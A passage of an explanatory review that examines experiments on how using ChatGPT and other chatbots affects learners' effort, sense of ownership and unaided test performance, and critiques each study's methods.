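All five differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The gap in recall existed at the end of the session and hardly changed over two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster. However, answering the questions the first time is practice at remembering, so students who took only the later test might have shown a different gap.

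For the first question, students had to recall a line of their own code. Straight after the session, 22 of the 26 Google users recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users. Two days later, 12 ChatGPT users and one Google user couldn't recall any part of a line. But recalling a line of code, like quoting an essay, is a weak test of understanding.

### Did ChatGPT remove germane load?

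Bergh and Vassar conclude that most of the effort ChatGPT saved was germane load, the working memory that students devote to the material itself. They base this on how the ratings changed from task to task. The ratings below come from their statistical model.

| Average | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, Google | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Effort, ChatGPT | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Difficulty, Google | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
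| Difficulty, ChatGPT | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Minutes, Google | 3.9 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Minutes, ChatGPT | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Effort rose less in the ChatGPT group (corrected p = .047), but the rise in difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers infer that the ChatGPT users noticed the tasks getting harder without working harder to match. They argue that if ChatGPT had removed only extraneous load, its users would have had spare capacity for learning and should not have remembered less.

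This account is plausible, but the researchers measured effort and difficulty, not germane load. They inferred the kind of load partly from how much the students remembered, which is the circular reasoning de Jong criticised.

The ratings also don't show that ChatGPT reduced effort more than difficulty. By the third task, effort had risen 1.1 points less in the ChatGPT group, and difficulty had risen 0.6 points less. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difficulty gap runs from −0.3 to 1.5, so the difficulty gap could be as large as the effort gap. Testing for a difference would require comparing the two gaps directly. ChatGPT may simply have made the tasks easier, partly by reducing how many parts of a function students had to keep in mind at once, which would lower intrinsic load.

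The bodily signals are inconclusive because the researchers lost much of the data. Their model of pupil size used 118 of 165 possible task recordings, and their model of heart-rate variability used only 53, from 24 students. Neither showed a significant difference in how the groups changed across tasks (corrected p = .308 and .853). Pupils narrowed in both groups on the later tasks, although students rated those tasks as harder. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or getting used to the screen may have hidden the effect of load.

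People may also misjudge their own load when they use AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White (2026) had 20 novice programmers read Java code with and without AI while responding to signals on their skin as a secondary task. Comparing these responses with the participants' ratings, White concluded that programmers don't accurately perceive the mental resources they use to manage AI tools. If that also holds for writing code, the ChatGPT users' lower ratings in Bergh and Vassar's experiment may partly reflect how the work felt rather than how demanding it was.

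### Sixteen minutes against 24

The ChatGPT users spent 16.4 minutes on the three tasks, and the Google users spent 24.1. Three ChatGPT users finished the last task in under a minute. The ChatGPT users as a group may have remembered less because they thought less deeply about the code or because they spent less time looking at it. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

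Bergh and Vassar deliberately didn't adjust the results for time, because ChatGPT itself changed how long students took. Adjusting would in effect compare students who took equally long. Random assignment makes groups similar before they start work, but it doesn't ensure that people selected for what they did afterwards are similar. A student who needed 16 minutes with ChatGPT was typical of that group, while one who needed 16 minutes with Google was unusually fast and probably a better programmer. If the Google student remembered more of her code, the reason could be her skill rather than the tool she used.

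In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show that adjusting for something the treatment could have changed, or selecting people by it, can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. They found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals had done one or the other.

Adjusting recall scores for time spent, even perfectly, removes part of ChatGPT's effect. Suppose students who use ChatGPT finish eight minutes sooner and score 12 percentage points lower on recall, and each extra minute with the code adds one point. The shorter time then accounts for eight of the 12 points, and everything else accounts for four. A teacher deciding whether to allow ChatGPT for homework needs the full 12-point difference, because her students will finish early too. The four-point difference would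 apply only if she allowed ChatGPT and made students spend just as long on the work. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this remainder the direct effect, and warns that adjusting for anything measured after treatment is almost always a bad idea.

AI doesn't always save time. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, students with unlimited AI access spent more time writing than the others, but only 25 percent of them would have submitted the essay as their own work.

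Researchers can separate time from depth of processing by making the shallower task take longer. Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, gave people a complicated task that required only shallow processing of words and an easy one that required deeper processing. The shallow task took longer, but people later recognised fewer of the words from it. Effort can also affect recall independently of depth. When Tyler, Hertel and colleagues varied both, high effort improved recall but depth had no significant effect.

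A similar experiment with ChatGPT could keep every student at work for 24 minutes, randomly assigning those who finished early either to reread the code or to explain it line by line. If the students who explained the code remembered more, time alone could not account for the difference.

### Exclusions after random assignment

Bergh and Vassar left four of the 59 students out of the analysis. One was assigned to the ChatGPT group but never used ChatGPT, and three (two in the Google group and one in the ChatGPT group) did not attempt the third task. These exclusions create the same problem as adjusting for time, because the tool can affect whether a student reaches the third task. Randomised trials usually guard against this with the intention-to-treat principle, which *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* describes as estimating the effect for all participants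 in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

The ChatGPT user who didn't reach the third task had asked for questions and hints instead of solutions, and the conversation kept returning to the same points until time ran out. Leaving this student out removes a case in which trying to learn from ChatGPT went badly. The two Google users who didn't reach the third task had tried to use the search engine like a chatbot, so leaving them out probably makes the Google group look more capable than it was.

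Four students can't account for the whole gap in recall. In the most extreme case, the two excluded Google users would have remembered nothing and the two excluded ChatGPT users everything. The averages straight after the session would then be:

Google: (26 × 53 + 2 × 0) / 28 = 49 percent

ChatGPT: (29 × 41 + 2 × 100) / 31 = 45 percent

The ChatGPT group would still be behind, but by 4 points instead of 12. The real figures are almost certainly closer to the published ones, and the researchers could report them because all 59 students completed the second quiz. The result for effort is more fragile because its corrected p-value of .047 is just below the usual threshold of .05.

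### Two ways of using ChatGPT

Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or the starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The group's averages therefore combine two very different activities, and the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

If the 14 who wrote their own code recalled 53 percent, as the Google users did, then the 15 who pasted must have recalled about 30 percent on average for the whole group to average 41 percent. If the 14 claimed 81 percent of the code as their own, the other 15 claimed about 11 percent. The wide spread of ownership ratings in the ChatGPT group (a standard deviation of 39 points, against 27 in the Google group) would fit this split. But the group's average recall would be the same if those who wrote their own code and those who pasted remembered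 equally little.

Even separate results couldn't show that pasting caused the poorer recall, because the weaker programmers may have been the ones who chose to paste.

### What each combination of results allows

Bergh and Vassar treat lower recall and lower ownership as converging evidence that the ChatGPT users were less engaged. Agreement between measures is more convincing when they don't share a cause, and these may well share one. A student whose code came from ChatGPT will probably report little effort, truthfully claim little of the code and remember few of its lines. All three results would then follow from ChatGPT having written the code, so they wouldn't be independent signs of disengagement.

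Joshi and Vogel found that load and ownership ratings were related when they encouraged longer prompts, but one can change without the other. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that AI assistance lowered both workload and ownership by about a point on seven-point scales. Personalising the AI's suggestions raised ownership by 0.43 points and left workload almost unchanged.

The table lists possible explanations for each combination of results when comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. "Unaided score" means the score on a later test taken without AI.

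| Load | Unaided score | Ownership | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Down | The AI did work that people would have learned from, or they finished sooner and saw less of the material. |
| Down | Down | Unchanged | People made a few choices that felt important but left most of the thinking to the AI, or they mistook its ideas for their own. |
| Down | Up | Down | People learned from studying the AI's solution but knew they hadn't written it. |
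| Down | Up | Unchanged | The AI removed tedious searching or confusing material, and people still did the work themselves. |
| Up | Down | Down | People struggled with long or muddled answers and had little attention left for the content. |
| Up | Down | Unchanged | The tool was distracting, but people still produced the work. |
| Up | Up | Down | People worked hard to check or understand something the AI had written. |
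| Up | Up | Unchanged | The AI's questions made people think harder, or people simply spent longer on the task. |

Bergh and Vassar's results belong in the first row, where the measures can't distinguish lost practice from lost time. Ownership generally helps show who produced the work, but it does little to explain why the test score changed. Load is also ambiguous, because scores improve in some of the four rows where it rises and worsen in others.

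*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots in a study of 85 participants. Participants learned least with a standard chatbot, although they felt they understood the material well. The chatbot that offered explanations from the user's "future self" imposed a higher workload, but participants learned most with the one that gave guided hints.

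### An invented class in which the measures disagree

Suppose 200 students take a programming pretest. Half score 5 out of 20 and the other half score 13. A researcher randomly assigns half of each group to write a program with ChatGPT and the rest to write it without. A week later, everyone takes a test without any tools.

| Students | Pretest (of 20) | Effort (1–9) | Share of code claimed | Test a week later (of 20) |
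|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no ChatGPT (50) | 5 | 7 | 80% | 9 |
| Stronger, no ChatGPT (50) | 13 | 5 | 90% | 13 |
| Weaker, ChatGPT (50) | 5 | 3 | 30% | 7 |
| Stronger, ChatGPT (50) | 13 | 5 | 60% | 17 |
| **Average without ChatGPT** | 9 | 6 | 85% | 11 |
| **Average with ChatGPT** | 9 | 4 | 45% | 12 |

On average, effort falls by two points and ownership by 40 percentage points, but the test score rises by one point. A researcher who measured only effort and ownership would probably report that ChatGPT reduced engagement, while one who measured only test scores would report a small benefit.

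The averages hide opposite effects on the test scores of weaker and stronger students. ChatGPT lowered the weaker students' effort from 7 to 3 and their test score from 9 to 7. The stronger students put in the same effort with ChatGPT as without it and scored 17 instead of 13, perhaps because they asked it to explain ideas they were ready to understand. Ownership fell in both groups, so the researcher couldn't have used it to tell who was learning less.

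These comparisons are fair because the students took the pretest before anyone had ChatGPT. Dividing the ChatGPT users by whether they pasted in the task would be much less informative, because nobody can tell which students in the other group would have done the same. A pretest would therefore have been useful in Bergh and Vassar's experiment. They asked about programming experience, which was not significantly related to performance or recall, but years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. They would also have needed many more than 55 students to detect opposite effects in weaker and stronger programmers.

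### Other studies that combine the measures

The EEG study of essay writing also covered all three areas, but it measured brain connectivity instead of load ratings and used quotation to test memory. Joshi and Vogel's comparison of margin notes is closer to Bergh and Vassar's experiment, but in it AI summaries saved time and lowered load and ownership without a detectable loss of comprehension. The AI could also replace less of the work than in the programming experiment, because readers still had a text to read and passages to select, whereas a programmer could paste in the task and submit the answer.

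Two larger experiments measured effort, ownership and later work without AI, but neither tested memory. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people prepared for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 documents. The researchers took away the AI and the case files before participants answered written questions, but let them keep their notes and AI transcripts, so a good answer might still have contained the AI's analysis.

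In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write about the four-day working week and then, without AI, judge eight AI-written passages on the topic. Some had a chatbot that would write text from the start, while others had one that offered only guidance until they had stated a position and an argument for it. The second group reported more effort than the first (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but ownership did not differ significantly between the groups. The second group judged the passages about as accurately as the first and finished in 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2. Everyone could still consult the source summaries, so the task tested judgement more than recall.

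Su and colleagues also controlled for time by adding a group in which the chatbot could write text after a set delay, whatever the participant had written by then. Each participant's delay matched that of a person in the second group. The time-matched group spent almost as long on their essays as the second group (27.6 minutes, against 28.0) and reported similar effort. They judged the passages about as accurately but took 2.9 minutes longer. The extra effort therefore doesn't seem to have depended on making people state an argument first, although doing so may have helped them work faster later. The researchers recruited the time-matched group separately, so other differences between the participants could have contributed to these results.

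In the time-matched group, 34 of the 94 people submitted their essays without ever getting access to the writing feature, 14 of them because a timer failed. Su and colleagues kept all 34 in the analysis, because dropping those affected by the timer would have removed people with especially long waits. But they excluded 47 people for failing attention checks. One check came after the writing task, so a tool that bored or tired people could have affected who failed it.

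### Adding Bloom levels

Bergh and Vassar's quiz doesn't show whether ChatGPT affected some levels of thinking more than others, because it mixes concepts with details of the code and gives a single total. To add an outcome based on Bloom's taxonomy, they would need questions at several levels about the same material, such as a student-written function that finds the largest number in a list.

| Bloom level | Possible question |
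|---|---|
| Remember | What value did your function start with as the largest so far? |
| Understand | Why does the function have to look at every number? |
| Apply | Change the function so that it finds the smallest number. |
| Analyse | This version fails when every number is negative. Find out why. |
| Evaluate | Which of these two working versions would you use for a very long list, and why? |
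| Create | Design a function that finds the longest run of rising numbers. |

Ten questions would be too few, since there would be fewer than two per level on average. The researchers would also need questions of similar difficulty at each level, and raters who agreed on each question's level without knowing how the groups had scored.

The hardest requirement is to make the questions equally new to everyone. The researchers could do this by writing new problems that neither group had seen, and a different set for the test 48 hours later. This would be better than searching the chat logs for students whom ChatGPT had already warned about lists of negative numbers, because dropping the "analyse" question for those students alone would be another exclusion after assignment.

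## What can people do once the AI is taken away?

Ratings of cognitive load and ownership depend on people's impressions of their own work. Researchers can check these ratings against a test taken without AI, which doesn't rely on those impressions, though it measures learning rather than engagement.

In some experiments, people who had worked with AI did worse on tests without it than people who had never had it. In others, they did about as well or better.

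### Three kinds of unaided test

Suppose a student practises fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 with a chatbot. A researcher could then test her in three ways:

- For an immediate withdrawal test, the researcher closes the chatbot and gives her a similar problem a minute later.
- For a delayed recall test, the researcher waits a week before giving her the problem.
- For a transfer test, the researcher gives her a kind of problem she hasn't practised, such as working out how much fuel is left in a tank after two trips.

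After a student has practised fractions with a chatbot, an immediate test without it measures what she can do alone, but her score may also reflect irritation at losing the chatbot. That irritation should have faded a week later, so a delayed test gives better evidence of learning, provided she hasn't studied in the meantime. A transfer test is the best check on whether she understands fractions or has only memorised steps. Researchers can also give a transfer test after a delay.

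### Practice problems

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. The experiment consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a school in Turkey, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books, notes or laptops. During practice, one group used textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

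| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These figures are percentages of the comparison group's average, not percentage points. If that group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base users would have averaged about 50.

Most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, and the answer was right only 51 percent of the time, so some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as in giving hints.

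Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Wrong answers can't explain it, because they gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with SAT practice reading questions. Some participants had the AI in a sidebar and others worked without it. After about ten minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to work on alone. They could skip any problem.

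| Last three problems | Solved: never had AI | Solved: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading (168) | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (p = .239).

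The second experiment gives a more trustworthy estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. They kept 185 of the 191 people with AI and only 120 of the 163 without it, so the group without AI probably lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, they used a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

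A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so some of the gap comes from people not trying. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79 percent (71/90) of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83 percent (77/93). This comparison is rough because people may have skipped the problems they found hardest.

Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that solving a problem alone feels slow after instant answers, and that people who rely on AI don't find out what they can do themselves. But participants received the same pay however they answered, and skipping was the quickest way to finish. Someone who had just watched an AI solve 11 fraction problems might also see little point in doing three more by hand.

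In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 percent, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI, even though both had worked alone. Those 37 people were therefore probably more skilled or more motivated, although the groups had similar scores on the three easy pretest problems. Such a difference could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

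### Programming

The C programming students who used ChatGPT recalled less about their code and about general concepts than those who used Google. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar gap among people who already programmed regularly. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

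The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way (p = .010). The AI users were not significantly faster, though all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

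The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped people learn, though they didn't randomise how many errors people met. Their explanation fits the idea of "desirable difficulties", which Barcaui (2025) describes as challenges that make studying less fluent but improve long-term retention.

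They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
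| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

With only two to seven people in each row, the exact scores mean little. People also chose how to work, and those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The comparison between people who typed out the AI's code by hand and those who pasted it is more informative. Those who typed it took longer but didn't score noticeably better, so spending more time on the code didn't seem to help if they spent it copying.

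Shen and Tamkin's early trials also show how hard it is to keep a comparison group free of AI. In the first, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of programming education with 1,069 students. Exam scores were slightly higher with AI (g = 0.14), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47. In three of the ten studies, students could still use AI during the exam, so the average mixes assisted and unaided performance. When Maier and colleagues separated the two, they found:

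| Exam | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Even after accounting for the exam rules, the true effects seem to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.37. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of courses would have effects between −0.43 and 0.31, a range that includes substantial losses and gains. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and the others compared groups that may have differed from the start.

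### Essays and unfamiliar topics

Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which 117 university students wrote an essay with either ChatGPT or another form of support. The ChatGPT group's essays improved more, but its knowledge gain and transfer at the end of the session did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

Fan and colleagues called this pattern "metacognitive laziness". Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking. Yan and colleagues explain that students left tasks such as reviewing the criteria and checking drafts against the marking scheme to ChatGPT, when doing them themselves would have helped them learn to judge their own writing. "Laziness" may be unfair to students who just wanted to write a good essay. The lack of a significant difference in knowledge doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect. With 117 students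 in at least three groups, a comparison between two groups would typically be uncertain by about 0.45 standard deviations in either direction, enough to hide a useful gain or a serious loss.

The Middlebury experiment found that access to AI during a 35-minute session improved students' scores on later unaided tests. Straight after the session, students who had worked without AI answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations (0.27 in an earlier version of the paper). A week later, students who had worked without AI answered 50.0 percent correctly, and access added 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.44. The session itself raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations.

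Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted it, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. This correction is imperfect because AI access may have influenced who cheated. They roughly estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating doesn't explain the later result.

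The second session also included an essay on a new question about the same topic, which is closer to a transfer test. Graders rated essays by students who previously had AI access 0.24 standard deviations higher overall (p = .083). The largest difference was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35, p = .018), but graders scored five qualities, so this could be a chance result.

The 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes pooled also tested people without AI, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. Their average gain was 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But several of the AI tools had instructions or restrictions to support learning, so the average may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

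### Lawyers, support agents and doctors

Workers whose work improves most with AI may not learn the most from it. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) that tested a custom AI drafting assistant with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. After three months, the lawyers redlined a document (marked changes on it) without AI. On this task, the benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain.

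Senior lawyers may have known enough to see why a suggestion was better and reuse the idea later, while junior lawyers may have accepted good suggestions without understanding them. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. Juniors showed no average gain, but that doesn't mean they got worse. Dividing 133 lawyers by seniority also leaves small groups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on text from the company's top performers. During system outages, agents kept part of their productivity gains, which suggests they had learned some of the assistant's methods.

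Experienced workers may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after doctors began using an AI system that detects growths in the bowel. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent after. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, and the system only points out growths in an image, so the result may not apply to chatbots. But the drop may be an example of deskilling, which experiments with students rarely test.

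### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement may depend on whether the AI did the task that people were later tested on. In the experiments with school mathematics and fractions, people were supposed to learn by solving problems, but the AI could solve the problems for them, and the test contained more problems of the same kind. At Middlebury, the AI could write the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts that students could learn from the AI's explanations.

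The Trio experiment fits this account less well, since its quiz tested understanding and didn't ask people to write code. Incentives may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. Incentives don't explain everything, though, because the Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades and the GPT Base users still did worse. Their practice work also counted, which gave them a reason to copy answers.

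The time available also matters. Middlebury students had 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, and most used all of it. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not carry over to ordinary coursework, where students can use AI to finish early. They cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who found that among Chinese secondary school students, the loss in exam scores from AI was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same. Working longer might not have protected the fast finishers, though, because they may have been less interested in the subject.

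The comparison groups also received different help. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer, so people without AI got both practice and feedback. Without the feedback, they would probably have learned less, and AI might have looked better by comparison. The Middlebury students without AI could search the web but had nobody to answer their questions.

Prior skill may explain the patent lawyers' results, but other studies don't fit a simple rule that AI helps experts and harms beginners. The Middlebury students gained even though they knew little about their topics, scoring about 30 percent on a multiple-choice test before they started. But they were skilled at studying, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4. In the Trio experiment, people with AI scored lower at every level of programming experience, though only four participants had three years or less.

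Results weren't consistently better or worse after longer exposure to AI, either. Liu and colleagues found harm after ten minutes, Contractor and Reyes found a gain after 35 minutes, and the junior lawyers showed no average gain after three months. Course length didn't explain the differences between the ten programming studies, but that is too few studies to rule out a link.

A drop in motivation when the AI is taken away could plausibly explain some of the immediate losses. If motivation were the only cause, the gap should close once people get used to working alone. The C programming students' recall gap remained after 48 hours, but that test required memory rather than persistence with new problems. To separate motivation from learning, researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' second experiment, test half of the participants the next day and pay some of them for correct answers.

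### Did people know how much they had learned?

In three of the experiments, people reported on their own learning as well as being tested on it. The table compares each group with people who had no AI.

| Group with AI | How they rated their learning or performance | How they did on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, GPT Base | Thought they had learned as much | Worse |
| Turkish students, GPT Tutor | Thought they had done better | About the same |
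| Middlebury students | Rated their knowledge about the same | Better |
| Trio developers | Said they had learned less | Worse |

Only the developers' ratings matched their quiz results. Some of those who used AI wrote that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. They may have noticed the gaps in their knowledge while taking the quiz, since they answered the survey afterwards. The Turkish students didn't think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, according to The Hechinger Report.

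These mistakes are understandable, because a student can't observe what she would have learned by studying another way. Experience with AI may help a little. At the end of the Middlebury experiment, students who had access to AI guessed that it had raised their scores on the last test by 3.0 percentage points, which was close to the actual effect and far more accurate than the guesses of students without access. But both groups underestimated their scores, guessing about 37 or 38 percent when the average was 51 percent.

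Difficulty ratings were no better a guide to learning. Developers with AI found the Trio tasks easier than those without it did, but the two groups found the quiz about equally hard, even though the AI group scored lower. Middlebury students with AI access enjoyed the session more (by 0.58 points on a 0-to-10 scale) but didn't feel noticeably more skilled or effective.

All of these comparisons use group averages. Within each group, the people who felt they had learned more may still have scored higher. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to compare each person's rating with their score, separately for people with and without AI. If they did, a teacher could use the ratings to identify struggling students, but not to decide whether the class should have AI.

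### How long do the follow-ups last?

Most of these tests came on the same day as the work with AI. The Middlebury students took theirs after a week, and Akgun and Toker tested their students after three weeks. The patent-lawyer experiment had the longest follow-up, at about three months, but it tested lawyers at the end of a period when they could use the tool, so it doesn't show what people remember three months after they stop using it.

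Records from whole courses cover longer periods but are weaker evidence of cause. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, who studied results from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones. Their performance on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, didn't decline. A general loss of mathematical skill should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI use is a likely explanation. However, the researchers couldn't see what students did outside ALEKS, so they couldn't check whether the students who did worse were the ones who had used AI.

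## Which ways of using AI keep people thinking?

Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints avoided the losses seen in students whose chatbot gave answers. Similarly, developers who asked AI only about concepts did better than most of those who had it write their code. Which parts of a task people hand to AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it.

Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, describe offloading as beneficial when AI takes over extraneous load and detrimental when it takes over the intrinsic work of retrieving knowledge, analysing it and building an argument. In the beneficial kind, a student might have AI check her grammar and use the freed capacity to weigh evidence.

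### Telling them apart before the test

This distinction is useful to researchers only if they can apply it before they see the results. Otherwise they could call offloading beneficial whenever scores rise and detrimental whenever scores fall. De Jong made the same complaint about germane load.

Some of Lodge and Loble's examples are hard to classify. They treat asking AI to brainstorm counter-arguments as beneficial, but they also list generating ideas among what a student misses when AI writes her essay. Thinking of counter-arguments may be the hardest part of the assignment. Even grammar is extraneous only for students who aren't trying to learn it.

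A researcher could avoid this problem by listing the steps of a task and marking the ones students are supposed to learn. If the aim of a physics exercise is to interpret a graph, having AI draw the graph should do no harm, but having AI interpret it should lower scores on a later test of interpretation. This prediction could be wrong, because drawing a graph might help students understand it.

It could also fail because people can learn from work that AI has done. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but wrote better letters in later tests without the tool, even compared with people who had received feedback from human editors. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern when beginners study worked examples.

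A study by Hong and colleagues (2025), which Lodge and Loble cite, comes closer to testing the distinction. Teachers taught some of its 240 students to delegate lower-order writing tasks, such as brainstorming and grammar, and to concentrate on analysis and evaluation. These students' critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison groups. The researchers specified in advance what students should hand over, but the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start. The students taught to delegate may also have improved more simply because they practised analysis more.

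### Following the AI when it is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. By contrast, someone who offloads a sum to a calculator still decides what to do with the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes surrender from offloading by whether the AI's output supports the user's judgement or replaces it.

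To observe surrender, Shaw and Nave tested whether people followed an AI when it gave wrong answers. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. A third of the participants worked alone, while the rest could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

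| | Correct answers, all puzzles | Followed the chatbot, if consulted |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 percent against 65), although it was wrong about half the time.

Because the chatbot's errors were assigned at random, they must have caused most or all of the drop in accuracy. But the 79.8 percent figure exaggerates how often people surrendered. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed to draw out the same wrong answer that the chatbot gave. A participant who reached the wrong answer of 20 cents on her own, then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having followed it.

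The accuracy scores allow a better estimate. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If the chatbot made no difference to the other puzzles, the whole drop of 14.3 points came from the ones where they asked:

14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points

So on roughly a quarter of those puzzles, the chatbot's error replaced a correct answer the person would otherwise have given. This is a large effect, but well short of four in five.

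The test also can't detect surrender when the AI is right, because people will accept the answer whether or not they checked it. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred", but the experiments recorded people's confidence, not whether they knew they were giving the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave also acknowledge that following an AI can be sensible if it is usually more accurate than the person asking.

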